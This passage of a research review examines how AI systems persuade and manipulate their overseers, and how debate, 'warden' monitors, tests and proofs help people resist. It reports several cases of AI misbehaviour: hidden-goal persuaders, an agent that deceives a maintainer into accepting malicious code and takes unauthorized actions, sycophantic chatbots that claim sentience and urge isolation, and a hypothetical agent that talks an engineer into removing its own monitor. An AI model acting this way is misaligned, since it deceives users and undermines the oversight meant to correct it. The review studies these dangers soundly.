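| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 31% | 46% |
| Rahman and colleagues | A debate | 15% | 45% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 44% | 41% |
| Carro and colleagues | A debate | 11% | 35% |

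Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from giving up right answers. Judges with a single adviser corrected at least as many of their mistakes as judges who saw a debate, but they also gave up far more right answers. In Rahman's experiment, 51 percent of judges who began with the right answer gave it up when the single adviser argued against it.

The newer experiment is less conclusive than its headline figures make it look. People who read a debate happened to start ten points below those with a single adviser, so they had more mistakes to correct. They finished nine points ahead, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

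Both experiments also used an adviser that was wrong about half the time, and few employers would keep one like that. In Rahman's sessions, judges ended up with the right answer 84 percent of the time when the single adviser was right and 37 percent when it was wrong. If they reacted in the same way to an adviser that was right on a share *p* of claims, their accuracy would be

0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*),

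which reaches debate's 70 percent when *p* is also about 70 percent. With a more reliable adviser, people would do better to skip the debate. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading AI model that argued for whichever answer it thought right. Debate might still be worthwhile for the rare decision on which a normally reliable agent is wrong and the harm would be great, such as the removal of its own monitor.

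Adding more judges helped if they voted separately. When Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three, the majority was right 43 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the second figure to 65 percent. In another experiment, small groups discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent after it, but their confidence rose. One ally helped Asch's participants a great deal, but they could see the right answer for themselves, and people who can't may get little more than reassurance from others.

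Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models would not be safe either. Debate raised the accuracy of one model, GPT-5.2, from 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of a small open model from 72 to 48 percent.

### A second AI that warns the user

A debate requires an AI system to argue the other side of every question. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler arrangement, in which a second AI system, the "warden", watches the conversation and warns the user privately. After each of the persuader's messages, the warden either stays silent or sends the user a short note that explains what looks suspicious and suggests a response. It cannot see the persuader's private reasoning or block its messages.

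Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI assistant. They chose between two job candidates, decided which files a coding assistant could open, picked a business plan and invested in one of three funds. In two of the four conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting access to all of the user's personal files or selling a fund with a high fee. Only some participants had a warden.

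People made the choice the persuader wanted 65 percent of the time without a warden and 30 percent of the time with one. Nobody made the decisions without an assistant, so some people might have chosen the persuader's option anyway, but this does not explain the difference between the groups. The warden cut the persuader's success rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the tasks. In the hiring task, the reduction was 19 points and could have been due to chance.

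The warden also raised false alarms. When the assistant was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the hiring task, the warden mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Some other false alarms did little harm. For example, people who refused to give an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to upload the files it needed instead.

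Whether the warden is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. It would prevent about 35 bad decisions in 100 conversations with a manipulative assistant and spoil about 9 good ones in 100 conversations with an honest assistant. If only one conversation in 100 were manipulative, each bad decision prevented would have to matter about 24 times as much as each good decision lost. A bad decision to remove a hospital's monitoring software might matter that much, but bad decisions on most everyday requests would not.

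The warden in this experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped even though it was weaker than the persuader, Gemini 3 Flash. Wachowiak and colleagues compared wardens of different strengths only in simulations, where AI models replaced the users.

| Warden in the simulations | Persuader's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak, no more capable than the simulated user | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
| As capable as the persuader | 10.8% |

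The simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than people did, so the table probably overstates how much a warden would protect a person. In a separate set of simulations, the persuader succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden explained its concerns than when it could only announce a risk.

A weak warden may do well because it was told to watch for signs that are fairly easy to recognize: false urgency, appeals to guilt and growing pressure after a refusal. The hospital engineer's agent is polite and most of its claims are true, so a warden would have fewer of these signs to notice. The poor results in the hiring task suggest that a weak warden would also struggle when a decision depends on weighing several legitimate considerations.

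### When experts disagree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much specialists agree about which AI safety research is worth doing. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals, which ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. The researchers first scored proposals alone, with about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

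Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. After the discussions, agreement between pairs was 49 percent overall, but 68 percent for judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence.

Baig and colleagues then selected 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. On the 50 comparisons for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

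So even in cases selected because one researcher saw a clear winner, other specialists would prefer the other proposal about a fifth of the time. A persuader could argue for the less popular proposal with reasons that a competent researcher sincerely accepts. Like the analysts in the coin-flip trial, an overseer who was persuaded would not have made an obvious mistake. The persuader would have even more opportunity in the many comparisons left out of the selection, where the specialists agreed about as often as chance would predict.

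Nobody tried to persuade these researchers, so the 77 percent measures agreement, not resistance to persuasion. Some of their disagreements had causes that more time might have removed. According to Baig and colleagues, in 17 percent of the disagreements one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know about relevant earlier work. In another 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, which an experiment might eventually settle. But 21 percent came from differences in how much they valued importance, novelty and feasibility, and no experiment can show whose priorities were right.

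A second AI system would not yet be a reliable tiebreaker. The best model Baig's team tested matched the selected judgments 60 percent of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance.

### Work that ends in a test or a proof

In software and mathematics, an overseer can often use a test or a proof instead of relying on her opinion of an argument. Not every question with a right answer allows this. For Recchia's questions about law and surgery, participants had only web pages to compare with GPT-4's reasoning, so they had to decide which explanation sounded better.

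Tests protect the overseer only against the errors they can detect. The programming problems that Wen and colleagues used came with an average of 34 tests each, which exposed errors that the students' own few tests had missed. If each test had an independent 10 percent chance of catching a particular fault, five tests would miss it 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), but 34 tests only about 3 percent of the time. Extra tests help less if they all examine the same easy cases, or if the system has learned in training what the overseer usually tests.

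A formal proof can cover every case at once. The author writes it in a language that a program called a proof checker can read, and the program accepts it only if each step follows from the rules. The overseer does not have to understand the proof or find it convincing.

The hospital engineer still has to decide whether the theorem means what she thinks it means. Her agent might prove that the other monitor catches every fault on a certain list. She could rely on that result without trusting the agent, but the proof would not establish whether the list was complete. If the agent had also written the list, she would need someone who knew the hospitals' equipment to look for missing faults.

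## Reports from people using deployed chatbots

Most of what researchers know about AI influence over many months comes from people using chatbots in their own lives, and almost none comes from controlled studies. Researchers did not randomly assign people to use chatbots heavily, and many of these users came to their attention because something had gone wrong. Their accounts show what can happen to a user, but not how often or whether it would have happened without the chatbot.

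### How often conversations with Claude went wrong

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025, so it did not depend on people reporting harm. The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace users' own values with the AI's, or lead users to act against their values. They examined single conversations and could not follow anyone over time. Because they could seldom see what users valued or did afterwards, they mostly rated the potential for harm.

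To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check, more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every severe case as moderate would still meet it.

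| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | How common severe cases were | Users' ratings of moderate and severe cases | Ratings when the harm seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
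| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 of them a day in the first row alone.

The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers did not ask anyone to rate a conversation again weeks later. For the last column, they looked for signs within the conversation that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on the AI's advice. Signs of acting on advice included regret, for example about sending a message that Claude had drafted, so these users' lower ratings are unsurprising. The ratings for beliefs are more informative, because users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations well. Their ratings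 therefore could not be used to detect the problem.

Anthropic, whose staff led the study, emphasizes that users were not passive victims. They asked questions such as "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answer. This interpretation serves the company's interests, but it also fits the researchers' summaries of the conversations. Claude seldom invented a false belief. It more often confirmed what a user already suspected, and the user then built on that.

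About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. The low rate for software should not reassure the hospital engineer much, because the rating scale treated help with technical tasks as harmless. If her agent talked her into removing its monitor, the study's methods might not flag the conversation.

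### What users came to believe

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 reports that a support group had collected through its website. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, which are fixed beliefs that a person keeps despite conflicting evidence. The clinicians agreed only moderately about which reports did. In 47 of the 102, the person believed the AI was conscious. Others believed they had a religious role or had made a great scientific discovery.

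*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users. Many of the conversations began with ordinary requests. One person discussed physics with a chatbot, received a mistaken explanation, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

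All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one case it claimed or implied that it was. In more than a third of its messages, it also told users that their ideas were enormously important. That proportion is rough, because an AI model labeled the messages and human reviewers rejected about a third of the positive labels they checked.

Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But in *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had newer models continue such conversations from partway through and found that these models still behaved in ways associated with delusions.

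### Isolation and recovery

Social isolation was mentioned in 57 percent of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analyzed, including 84 percent of those by relatives and others but only 31 percent of those by users. Users may not have noticed how far they had withdrawn, or relatives may have written mainly about the worst cases. Some users may also have been isolated before they started using a chatbot, since companionship was the most common reason for using one.

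Some chatbots encouraged isolation. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists cases from press reports, including a man whose chatbot advised him to stop taking prescribed medication and cut all social ties. Another chatbot encouraged a user with bipolar disorder to cut off the people who were helping.

Contact with other people did not always help. One user in the study by Moore and colleagues showed the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted what it had said about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and convinced the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress. An engineer who pastes a colleague's objection into her conversation with an agent similarly lets the agent reply last.

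Researchers know much less about what ended these episodes. Only 8 of the 185 reports described a recovery, and 30 described continuing symptoms. Among the reports that gave a duration, the median was four months.

In some cases, the family noticed the problem. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after she had gone a week without sleep. She had delusions of grandeur and heard voices. When her parents took away her phone, they found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Doctors were also investigating a possible physical illness, so even a recovery would not have shown whether losing the phone had helped.

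Catching a chatbot in a falsehood may not end a user's attachment to it. One of the 19 users recognized that the chatbot might have lied, but made excuses for it and promised not to abandon it. By contrast, some members of high-control groups left after they saw a leader break the rules.

### Cause or coincidence

A chatbot might cause delusions in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. People who are already becoming ill might also spend more time with chatbots and tell them about their delusions. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's flattery and errors.

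Medical records best support the idea that chatbots worsen existing symptoms. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of about 216,000 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis, a loss of touch with reality. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases, and it seemed to have started symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

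Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned only harmless AI use. The difference might mean that chatbots triggered the illness, though 24 of the 28 had received outpatient treatment before. The researchers relied on clinicians' notes rather than conversations, so they could easily have misjudged whether the chatbot use or the illness came first. They also included only people diagnosed with psychosis, and would have missed anyone who held a strange belief for a few months and never saw a psychiatrist.

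Individual cases often have possible causes besides the chatbot. The 13-year-old had a fever and had not slept. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had triggered the episode. The 19-year-old in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) was already in treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

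The strongest evidence that chatbots contribute to users' delusions comes from the order of messages. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, compared two statistical models of conversations like those of the 19 users. The model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the conversations much better than the one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 29 percent of their messages and the users in 15 percent of theirs. These results make it hard to argue that the chatbots simply repeated what users told them, but they don't show that the users would have stayed well without the chatbots.

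In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people a week. Many people in a population that large would have such emergencies even if chatbots did not exist, so the total alone cannot establish whether chatbots contribute to them.

Chatbots therefore probably make some developing illnesses worse, but the evidence that they make healthy people ill comes from very few cases. We can infer little from either finding about the risk to a healthy engineer at work. Flattering chatbots also differ from the persuader she faces, because they mostly encouraged beliefs that users already held or were moving towards, while a persuader pushes for a particular answer.

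### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

Before the update's release, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and its scores on automated tests were generally good. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery, so they had no score to support their concern. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later admitted was the wrong decision.

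User approval probably also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Asking users whether they are pleased is a poor way to find out what went wrong with a model trained to please them. The hospital engineer's employer would have the same problem if it used reviewers' satisfaction to judge an agent trained on their approvals.

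The testers' unease was an attitudinal judgment, and it was a better guide than the measurements. But one success does not show that an employer should always act on such unease. The employer would also need to know how often experienced testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless.

### A software maintainer who refused

Unlike the flattering chatbots, the AI agent that tried and failed to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code had a definite goal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* on the July 2026 test explains that the agent used deception although nobody had told it to.

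AISI found that agents had taken unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had deliberately disabled some safety filters, and it could not be sure when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world. The investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but it is only one case. The maintainer could inspect the code and had no long history with the agent. The hospital engineer can also inspect code, but her agent's good record gives her a reason to look less closely.

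### Lemov and the history of mind control

The historian of science Rebecca Lemov places chatbots in a history that runs from the Korean War camps to social media. Lemov argues in *The Instability of Truth* (2025) that brainwashing is more common than people think and that its victims often fail to recognize it. In an interview with Harvard's news site, she uses the term "hyper-persuasion" for highly targeted techniques in modern media. She describes a series of disorienting shocks followed by "milieu control", in which messages reach the person only from certain sources.

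Some users' experiences resemble milieu control. These users withdrew from other people, and a few chatbots urged them to. But a chatbot cannot enforce isolation as the prison authorities in China and Korea did, and the girl's parents could take her phone away.

Lemov is also right that people can fail to notice influence. For example, some users gave high ratings to conversations that had misled them. But this idea becomes untestable if a person's denial counts as evidence of brainwashing, as it did for many deprogrammers. A design like the coin-flip trial avoids that problem.

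The evidence gives less support to the rest of the comparison. Lemov says that brainwashing combines persuasion with coercion, but chatbots had no power to punish users for leaving. Some users felt unable to stop, and 13 percent of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analyzed mentioned compulsive use, but compulsion is different from a captor's threats. The users Moore and colleagues studied also didn't typically begin with shocks, and many began with a hobby or a practical question and received praise. Lemov's example of successive shocks is scrolling through alarming posts, which fits social media better than chatbots.

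The older history also supports her argument less than it may seem to. She thinks mind control is often remarkably effective, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Instability of Truth*, but the Korean camps converted hardly anyone.

Lemov thinks that brainwashing works more through emotions than ideas, and advises people to notice their emotional reactions. This advice might have helped some of the 19 users, all of whom formed strong bonds with a chatbot. It would help the engineer less, because she might not feel anything unusual in response to an argument built on facts and evidence.
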